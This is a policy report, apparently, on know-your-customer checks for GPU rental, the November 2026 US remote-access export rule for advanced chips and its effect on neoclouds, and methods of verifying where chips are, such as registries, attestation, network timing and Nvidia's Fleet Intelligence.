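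A reseller can pass every step honestly because it is a real company with known owners, and its stated purpose is to rent the GPUs to others. A check that stops there misses the actual user. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers, but it defined these as foreign persons with a "formal business relationship" to resell the service. That definition might not have covered a tenant that quietly sublets half its cluster. The remote-access rule is broader here because it covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

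Brokers also have a commercial reason to resist, because a neocloud that learned their customers' names could approach those customers directly. To avoid this, an independent firm could check a broker's customers, tell the neocloud only whether they had passed, and keep the names for investigators. Similarly, FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to let banks get ownership information from third parties, as long as the customer certifies that it is accurate.

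Ansari considers buyers who split an order among several providers the main challenge for KYC. Each neocloud may see only an ordinary customer of moderate size. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report in a standard form so that someone can combine the reports.

Whoever combined the reports would have to match them by beneficial owner as well as by customer name, since one developer can rent through several companies. This matching depends on the ownership check, which can seem like a formality for a single order. Many matches would be innocent, because startups use several providers to get a better price or because none has enough GPUs free. The customer should therefore be asked about a match before anyone cuts off service. A developer could still avoid being matched by giving a different false owner for each front company, but it would have to maintain a separate false story for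 each one.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, objected to Commerce's proposal on privacy grounds. Its *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* points out that a provider can't identify its foreign users without asking its American users to prove they are American. The proposal would have required providers to collect and store foreign users' names, addresses, phone numbers, card or wallet numbers, and the time and IP address of every login. CDT thought this was excessive and might breach the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

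CDT also argued that Commerce's rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a US law that bars cloud companies from disclosing such details about their subscribers without a subpoena or other legal process. The rule would have required companies to disclose the details whenever they learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model covered by the rule. CDT asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures, limit them to companies outside the Act, or explain how the disclosures complied with the Act.

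Heim and colleagues answer general privacy concerns by pointing out that their proposal would cover few customers. These would be companies running very large jobs, and data-protection law mostly protects individuals. This is a good defence of a rule that starts at hundreds or thousands of GPUs, but not of Commerce's proposal, which covered ordinary cloud accounts because it grew out of an order about hackers. Heim and colleagues themselves thought some of the measures then under discussion might be too broad. Even a narrow rule would collect some personal data, such as a beneficial owner's birth date and home address. The conflict with the Stored Communications Act is probably for Congress to settle, because an executive order can't override a statute.

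The second objection is that checks cost small providers proportionally more than they cost Amazon. This too depends heavily on the threshold. A neocloud with 2,048 H100s has room for at most two customers above 758 H100s, where the remote-access rule starts, so it would rarely need to do a full check. It would still have to pay for legal advice and a secure record system, which is a real burden for a small firm but modest next to the price of the hardware. If a marketplace had to check every one of its thousands of customers, each renting a single machine for an afternoon, the checks could cost more than it earns from the rentals.

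Both objections favor a high threshold, but a low one makes it harder for buyers to avoid checks by splitting an order. One compromise is to run a quick identity check on every customer and the full procedure only once a customer's running total gets large. Regulators can also cut repeat checks. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to verify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. A neocloud could likewise check a regular customer once and update the file when something changes.

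American providers also worry about losing customers to foreign rivals. Heim and colleagues concede that oversight could affect what US companies can sell abroad, including to foreign governments. Commerce's proposal would have applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a Brazilian customer who objected to the checks could have gone to Nebius in Amsterdam. Heim and colleagues respond that industry should develop standards that reveal as little as possible and that other countries should adopt similar rules, though few have shown much interest so far.

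The remote-access rule avoids part of this problem because it applies based on the chips a provider uses, not the provider's nationality. An operator in Amsterdam that uses Nvidia hardware has to ask customers about Chinese ownership, just as an American company's Dutch subsidiary does. This works as long as customers want American chips enough to put up with the questions. At the end of 2026, GPUs are so scarce that few customers can be choosy, but providers will have more reason to worry about losing business once supply catches up.

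## Renting chips across borders

The remote-access rule exists because American export law used to cover the purchase of advanced chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, which the US government refused by default. But the company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from Shanghai, and most of the industry read the rules as requiring no permission for anyone involved.

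The gap came from the meaning of "export". BIS had long left rented computing outside its rules because, according to the BIS advice WilmerHale quotes, the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chip stays in its rack, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. BIS treated software in much the same way, according to Legal 500. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without it counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code.

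For AI, renting chips differs little from buying them. A company can train a model on rented accelerators and download the result, which is usually why it wanted the chips. Still, someone who wants to slow Chinese AI could reasonably prefer rentals to sales, because a provider that knows who its tenant is can cut off the tenant's access.

After BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review, which connects this to data centres selling computing to China. But import figures don't measure how much of the capacity Chinese tenants used. American cloud companies were also building there, and smugglers probably took some of the chips to other countries.

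### An Indonesian rental and the Megaspeed allegations

The Wall Street Journal reported on one such rental in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 servers, with about 2,300 chips, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with American export rules. Each rack has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so the cluster's total is roughly 83 million, about seven times the limit that BIS set a year later. The deal was legal under the rules as lawyers generally understood them at the time.

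The accusations against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, are more serious, and two of them are easy to confuse. One is that it rented chips to Chinese companies, which was probably lawful at the time. The other is that chips are missing, which would suggest smuggling. In 2025, Nvidia said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and Megaspeed said it followed the law. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, wrote in November 2026 that the US government had reportedly wanted to put the company on a "special entity list", presumably BIS's Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. That report does not show that the government found Megaspeed had broken the law.

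The two accusations call for different remedies. Inspectors could count Megaspeed's chips to find out whether any were missing, which even a perfect register of tenants would not show. They would need the register to learn who was using the chips, because a count would not tell them.

### The law before November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a controlled chip now needed a licence anywhere in the world if it was "to or for" a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls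 by having a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. The rule did not expressly address a Singapore company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese one.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, was far broader. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. A large cloud company could obtain one authorisation to build in many countries, but would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. BIS also redesigned its data centre authorisations because different companies might own a data centre, own its chips, guard them and use them. The rule would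 also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce any of this. According to National Law Review, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited rentals to China. This left rental under the older controls, and the chip industry spent a year and a half unsure which of them still applied. Further guidance from BIS on 31 May 2026 did not settle the matter. WilmerHale still described access through data centres in third countries as "less settled" before the November rule.

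American policy was also moving in two directions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out conditions on which the government might license sales of certain chips to China. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, and the seller must certify that the sale won't divert factory capacity from American customers. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give BIS express power over remote access to controlled technology, which it could use to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips than the ones they might be allowed to buy.

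BIS did not wait for the Senate. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that a recent executive order uses in place of "artificial intelligence".)

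### How the remote-access rule works

The rule controls what data centres do with chips and, separately, which countries the chips go to. A third part covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made at foundries abroad, so it has little to do with rental.

The data-centre control is meant to limit the use of advanced chips by restricted companies, which here means companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. A party needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with access to more than 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s.

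BIS counts only the computing available to restricted companies, whatever the size of the site. It reviews each licence application individually and allows no licence exceptions for this control.

Because a data centre can change tenants long after its chips arrive, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already covered. The owner or operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved or changed owner. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must notify the recipient that it will need one if it later gives restricted companies access above the limit.

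"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs. The new rule also requires a seller to obtain enough information about a data centre's customer checks to show BIS that it had no reason to expect a restricted use. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

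This reverses the usual advantage of not asking. Suppose a neocloud in Thailand has promised its tenants confidentiality and won't tell a server maker who they are. Before the rule, the server maker could have shipped the servers and truthfully said it didn't know who the tenants were. Now it must persuade the neocloud to answer, get the information elsewhere, apply for a licence or give up the sale. The neocloud may be innocent, but being honestly unable to answer has the same effect as refusing.

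The tenant may be serving a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS intends the control to cover a customer from an unrestricted country if it is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training or "providing SI models" to one. The last category could be very broad. If a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Sweden to run its chatbot, and one of its thousands of business customers is a Chinese bank, the French company is providing a model to a restricted company. BIS has published no method for working out what share of the 2,000 GPUs counts against the limit, though counting all of them would be strange. The operator in Sweden may have to ask its tenant for information the tenant has never needed to collect.

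A neocloud also has to add up what restricted companies use across its linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest. If a neocloud rents a Chinese tenant 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Frankfurt, and the tenant can send work to either site through one system, the total is probably 1,000. If the sites share only billing, there is a good argument that they are not linked.

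The exemption for commercial recommender systems is narrow. The exporter must file a report, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommending. A shopping site that uses GPUs to rank products would lose the exemption if it also ran a writing assistant on them. A neocloud that rents out bare metal can't easily tell these uses apart, so it would rely largely on its tenant's word.

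### The five added countries

Under the country control, shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. BIS judges each application partly on how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The government has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

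Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence for chips they receive. According to National Law Review, their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. The exemption doesn't cover the data-centre control, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to rent a large cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese tenant.

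Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals involving only preapproved entities. BIS's summary names only the five countries. The difference matters less because exports to the UAE already needed a licence under the 2023 controls.

The two controls can give different answers for the same chips:

| Case | Licence under the data-centre control | Licence under the country control |
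|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships 5,000 B300s to an American company's site in Johor, for European customers | No | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| The American company rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes | No |
| A Malaysian neocloud buys 100 H100s to rent to a local bank | No | Yes |
| A neocloud in Amsterdam rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | No |
| A neocloud in Texas rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No | No |

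### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

The explanation BIS published with the rule may cause neoclouds more trouble than the rule itself. BIS bases its 50% test for a data centre's main remote user on the word "for" in the 2023 control, and claims that the control has always covered such rentals. In its view, the control also covers chips that a restricted company bought, directly or through others. Companies that have broken this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to the passage Holland & Knight quotes.

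The test could affect many neoclouds that borrowed against a contract with a single large customer. If that customer was Chinese, the loan documents may show that everyone involved knew whom the chips were for, and the contract could become evidence of a violation.

### A Malaysian neocloud and its Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud owns 2,000 H100s in Johor, which it bought in 2025 when shipments to Malaysia did not need a licence. One of its tenants, a Singapore company wholly owned by a company in Shanghai, was renting 600 of them on 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect.

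The tenant is restricted because its ultimate parent is in China, even though its office is in Singapore. Its 600 GPUs have a combined TPP of 9.5 million, which is below 12 million, and it uses 30% of the site. On these facts, the neocloud doesn't need a licence to keep serving it, provided no other restricted tenant's use has to be added to this tenant's.

In January 2027 the tenant asks for 200 more GPUs, which would bring its total to 800 GPUs and 12.7 million TPP. No chip would cross a border, and the neocloud might only have to change an entry in its scheduling software. BIS would still treat this as a transfer, and the neocloud would need a licence before it gave the tenant access. It could supply 157 of the 200 GPUs without a licence, because 757 H100s have a TPP of just under 12 million.

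The 90-day transition period would not help here, because it covers only data centres that were already providing restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing before the rule appeared. If the tenant had been renting 800 GPUs on 19 November, the neocloud would have until 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the neocloud must have obtained its licence by then, not just applied for one. It would therefore depend on BIS to decide in time.

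If no licence arrives in time, the neocloud could probably comply by taking back 43 GPUs. At an illustrative $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would cost it about $940,000 a year, or 5% of what the tenant pays. A neocloud that rents 5,000 H100s to one Chinese tenant would have to take back 4,243 of them. It might then miss its loan payments unless it found new tenants quickly, which it probably could in a market as tight as the one at the end of 2026.

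The outcome also depends on the site's size. If the neocloud owned only 1,000 H100s, the tenant's 600 would make up 60% of its computing capacity. The tenant would still be far below 12 million TPP, but under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the company that sold the chips may have needed a licence in 2025 if it knew who would use them. The neocloud would need legal advice about that sale before planning to expand.

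Ownership is harder to classify if the Singapore-based tenant belongs to a man living in Shanghai rather than to a Shanghai company. The tenant then has no Chinese parent company, so it does not obviously meet the definition of a restricted company. Yet BIS expects data centres to check for ownership or control by "persons" in restricted countries, and Jones Day describes the rule as covering companies that such individuals own or control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be using a broad idea of an ultimate parent that includes control. A cautious neocloud would treat this tenant as restricted.

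If the neocloud ignored all this, BIS could not send agents to Johor, but it could put the neocloud on the Entity List or refuse licences for its next purchase. The neocloud now needs one of those licences for every new Nvidia chip it buys. This is a strong threat against a neocloud that wants to grow, but a much weaker one if the company plans to run its H100s until they wear out and then close.

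### What the rule leaves out

The most obvious omission is rental inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia could try to rent a larger one in Texas, although a cautious American provider might turn it away.

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is also gone, so it would not stop the tenant from sending its finished model home. The Remote Access Security Act might close this gap. Its supporters in the House say it is meant to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips, and that purpose does not seem to depend on where the chips are.

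The rule also does not cover tenants from unrestricted countries that work only for themselves. An Indian or Emirati company could rent 50,000 GPUs in Norway to train a leading model without needing a licence, or even having to file a report, under this control. BIS justifies the rule by the danger of better weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but applies it according to a company's nationality. That test is simple for a neocloud to apply and fits the rule's aim of limiting China's military and intelligence services, but it is a poor way to find dangerous work in general. A Chinese hospital needs a licence to rent 1,000 GPUs for reading X-rays, while a reckless developer in an unrestricted country does not need one.

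The rule does not require a neocloud to find out whether a tenant tests its models, secures their weights or reports accidents. BIS reviews licences individually and could attach such safety conditions to them, but the rule does not require it to. This omission is not a defect if the main concern is a Chinese developer's access to computing. However, the rule will identify only some Chinese tenants, mostly through licence applications to BIS, so it will not show who is training powerful models around the world.

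### Authority, retroactivity and vague terms

The dispute over BIS's authority is about whether it is regulating a chip or a service. WilmerHale argues that the agency appears to be extending its power to sales of computing by non-American companies. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover these sales. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control remote access without new legislation.

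BIS's best reply is that it is still regulating the chip. American law has long allowed it to restrict what a foreign buyer does with an American product, and a buyer can violate such a restriction without moving the product. For example, a factory might buy a machine tool to make car parts and then use it to make missile parts. By this reasoning, a neocloud that starts serving a Chinese tenant has changed what its chips are for. The argument is reasonable for new exports, where BIS can set conditions before it lets a chip leave. It is weaker for chips that buyers acquired when BIS was advising them that it did not regulate computing services.

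Congress has exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act, the law BIS relies on, from the usual judicial review of agency rules. A court may therefore not settle the question soon, and most companies that need chips will not want to bring a case.

BIS's claim about the past is harder to defend. The word "for" in the 2023 rule can be read as BIS reads it, since someone who buys chips to serve a particular customer is in a sense buying them for that customer. But BIS did not say so clearly in 2023. Mondaq's October 2023 summary says the rule was meant to stop companies from obtaining chips "through their foreign subsidiaries and branches", and does not mention rentals. Legal 500 says that before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to restricted destinations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable",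 and National Law Review mocks them at length.

A company that disclosed a past rental would be admitting to something that BIS might not be able to prove was unlawful, but keeping quiet would risk a heavier penalty if BIS's reading prevailed. Disclosure is probably safest for companies whose rentals look most suspect, such as one whose Chinese customer paid for the chips through an intermediary. A neocloud whose Chinese tenant happened to grow from 45% to 55% of its computing has a much better argument that it did nothing wrong, especially as BIS has not explained how to measure the share over time.

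Even companies that accept the rule have trouble with its vagueness. BIS does not define "significant volume". As WilmerHale notes, it also does not identify which prohibition the transitional licence would lift, so an operator can't be sure what to ask for in its application. It is also unclear whether an operator must add up unrelated Chinese tenants' use, which may determine whether a busy neocloud needs a licence at all.

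BIS could resolve most of these questions with a few pages of guidance. Companies must comply while BIS collects comments, so a neocloud with a large Chinese tenant may have to decide before BIS responds.

### First effects

In early December 2026, the rule's effects are mostly on contracts and paperwork. Chips already in transit when the rule appeared may still arrive under the old terms if they do so within 30 days. Suppliers that ship to American companies in the five countries must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month, so the first reports were due on 1 December. Existing tenants have until February, and the largest test of the rule will come when it is clear whether their providers have received licences.

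Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that neoclouds' contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need. A tenant partway through a three-year contract may never have agreed to name its own customers or report a change of ownership. The neocloud can ask for an amendment, but a tenant with a low price locked in has little reason to reopen the contract. Reselling makes the information harder to get, because each broker would have to obtain the same agreement to disclose it from the next.

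Sellers also face a new burden. A server maker used to check its buyer, and now has to judge whether the buyer's own checks are good enough. Large manufacturers can afford this and will probably write a standard questionnaire. For small neoclouds, the questionnaire may become the rule in practice, since a neocloud that fails to answer it could lose its supply of chips even if it has no Chinese tenants.

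American cloud companies gain an advantage in the five countries. They can receive chips in Johor without the country licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply and wait, even if it serves only Malaysian customers. When chips are scarce, a supplier may prefer the buyer it can ship to at once. The advantage may not last, because the president has also talked about restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

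The rule also disrupts companies that don't rent out chips. Its foundry provisions make it harder for designers of advanced chips from countries outside a favoured group to get their chips made. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for such companies in Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another vote in the House. Passage would largely settle whether BIS may control remote access in future, but would not by itself settle whether a neocloud that rented to a Chinese company in 2024 broke the law.

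## Verifying where chips are and who holds them

A BIS licence for a shipment of GPUs to Johor can't show whether the GPUs are still there a year later. The Malaysian government may not know. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of the importers.

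An authority can track where chips are by keeping a register of serial numbers, sending inspectors, verifying each chip's identity cryptographically, or timing how quickly a chip replies to a message. None of these is enough alone. A register contains only what owners report, an inspection can be out of date the next day, and verifying a chip's identity doesn't show where it is.

### Registers and inspections

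A chip registry links each chip's serial number to an owner and an address, much as a vehicle register does for cars. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry, and chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to it. Member governments could then see how much computing power each company or country held.

The hardest part would be registering the chips already sold. Sales records often stop at a server assembler, so someone would have to trace or re-register about 20 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers also won't report their transfers, so a registry would catch them only when someone compared it with other evidence, such as a chip sent for repair by a company not listed as its owner.

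Malaysia is planning a modest national version. It doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 12 November 2026 Johari said that the law would require the planned disclosure of GPU imports and electricity use, and that the government also wants to know each site's location and operator. He added that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

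Johari later narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the article, says most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and operators that only provide the building may not know who uses the machines.

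Electricity use is a poor way to count GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of a B200 as 1,000 watts, and notes that neither necessarily draws that much in use. If the GPUs at a site draw 7 megawatts at full power, they could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60% more TPP. The power used by other processors, cooling and networking adds further uncertainty. Power readings are better for detecting that GPUs are missing or unused. If an operator imported 10,000 GPUs six months ago and its site draws almost no power, the GPUs are either still in their boxes or at another location.

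Johari has not said whether operators will have to give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could export its B200s, fill the racks with older GPUs and still report the same total.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of a site's 10,000 GPUs are missing and inspectors look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. This works only if the operator can't predict the sample and the inspectors can recognise a real GPU. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro helped divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China in a scheme that involved dummy server shells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An inspector who only reads labels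 could miss that kind of fraud, but one who turned the server on and had each GPU identify itself would be much harder to fool.

### How far away a chip can be

Attestation can identify a GPU but does not show where it is. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a message that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificate. A valid signature shows that the message came from a particular genuine chip, and the signed message can also show that nobody has altered the chip's firmware.

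Timing can add this. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

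Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. Each extra millisecond of delay raises that limit by 100 km. This places the chip somewhere within a circle on the map, and more landmarks can narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

The calculation assumes that the reply comes from the chip. For that, the chip's key must not have leaked, and each message must include a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The calculation also assumes that the landmark's position and clock are right, and that the signal travels no faster than it would in fibre. Microwave and laser links through air or space are faster, carrying signals at nearly 300,000 km a second. A determined smuggler could build one, so a cautious verifier would take 10 milliseconds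 to mean a distance of up to 1,500 km.

Most errors make a chip look further away than it is. Cables don't run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, a chip next door to the landmark could appear 500 km away. The verifier should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. It can also subtract some time for signing, but no more than the fastest possible chip would need, because subtracting too much could make a distant chip look closer than it is.

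Smugglers can't easily exploit these errors. A virtual private network can disguise a chip's internet address but can't make its replies faster. If a server in Malaysia forwards the message to a hidden chip in China, the extra distance adds to the delay.

How useful this is depends on geography. Johor is about 25 km from Singapore, so a signal takes only a quarter of a millisecond to go there and back. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds can't be that far away, even with the fastest possible link, and a data centre that really is in Johor can easily meet that limit after allowing for routers and signing. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Even if we assume that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre, a chip there would have to reply to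 a local landmark within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China.

A chip's failure to reply to a location check proves very little about where it is. The chip may be broken, switched off or behind a firewall, or it may have been smuggled to China and disconnected from the network. For chips that do reply, response times can show that they are somewhere permitted, which leaves inspectors fewer chips to track down.

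### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional tool for keeping machines healthy. The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent monitors each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, along with the server's processor, disk, network use and drivers. The agent can read these things but can't change them.

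The service also runs attestation checks, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to an Nvidia server, which compares them with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or fail. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations. Owners of H100s, from the older Hopper generation, can enrol them but cannot run attestation on them. Nvidia's installation instructions also limit the check to machines not in confidential-computing mode, which protects a tenant's work from the company running the server. The limit for H100s seems to be in the service and not the chip, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of attestation for AI security on H100s.

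It is much less clear whether Fleet Intelligence measures a chip's location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes locations as "compute zones", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. A new server is "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone, so the zone is a label that the customer chooses. Some early press coverage wrongly took the zones as evidence that the software could detect where a GPU was.

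Other accounts describe a real measurement. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying The Register, says the service uses signed telemetry and network delays. Nvidia has also confirmed to Reuters that the service can show which country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The service could do that with just an internet address, which is far easier to fake than a short network delay.

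Accounts also differ on where the data go. In its launch post, Nvidia describes streaming telemetry to a cloud service that it manages, which keeps data for 365 days by default. But Nvidia's *Architecture* page for the agent describes sending data off-site as optional, since the agent can write to a local file instead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. These accounts can all be true if some customers run the agent without enrolling in the cloud service, but anyone who has to use the service for export audits presumably can't keep all their data local.

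On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS. It had reportedly already made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian companies seeking to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the new requirement covers "some" overseas providers, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* mentions no such limit. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

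Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is small next to the roughly 497,000 that CoreWeave alone had installed at the end of 2025, though CoreWeave is American and the new requirement wouldn't apply to it. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs non-US neoclouds hold, so nobody outside the company can work out what share the tool covers.

Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify location during an audit (TecnoAndroid, 2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia's obvious penalty would be to stop supplying a neocloud with chips. Like a refused BIS licence, this would hurt only a company that still wants more chips.

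It also matters who gives BIS the information. In TechRadar's account, Nvidia verifies the locations, while in TecnoAndroid's, customers demonstrate them. If the neocloud fills in a spreadsheet of compute zones for BIS, BIS is still relying on the neocloud's word. A timing result from a landmark the neocloud doesn't control would be much better evidence.

The agent runs on the server's operating system, which the tenant controls in a bare-metal rental. A neocloud may need to change its contracts to require tenants to keep the agent running, and even then a tenant could still switch it off. Nvidia's announcement does not seem to address this problem.

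### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips, according to the text published by the House China Select Committee. Companies would have had to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Commerce could also have kept a record of each exported chip's location and end user, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

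The bill has since become more flexible. A June 2026 version from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives Commerce a year and requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, says companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. A neocloud might therefore meet the requirement without a timing test. This seems sensible for Hanoi, where timing is weak, but a sworn declaration provides little assurance if the company making it is smuggling the chips.

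A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

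In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could comply, though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that the requirements are infeasible, at least for determining which country a chip is in.

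### A sold fleet, a moved server and a new tenant

Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicts that in two years people will be able to buy neoclouds for less than their current fundraising valuations, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia's Blowout Q2* (2026). This is one executive's guess, but if he is right, some fleets will end up with lenders that don't want to run them.

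If a neocloud in Finland defaults on the loan for its 4,096 H100s, the lenders can take over the special purpose vehicle that owns the chips and sell that company whole. The chips stay in the same racks, and the registry still shows the same legal owner, because only the company's owner has changed. The registry would show the sale only if it also recorded beneficial owners.

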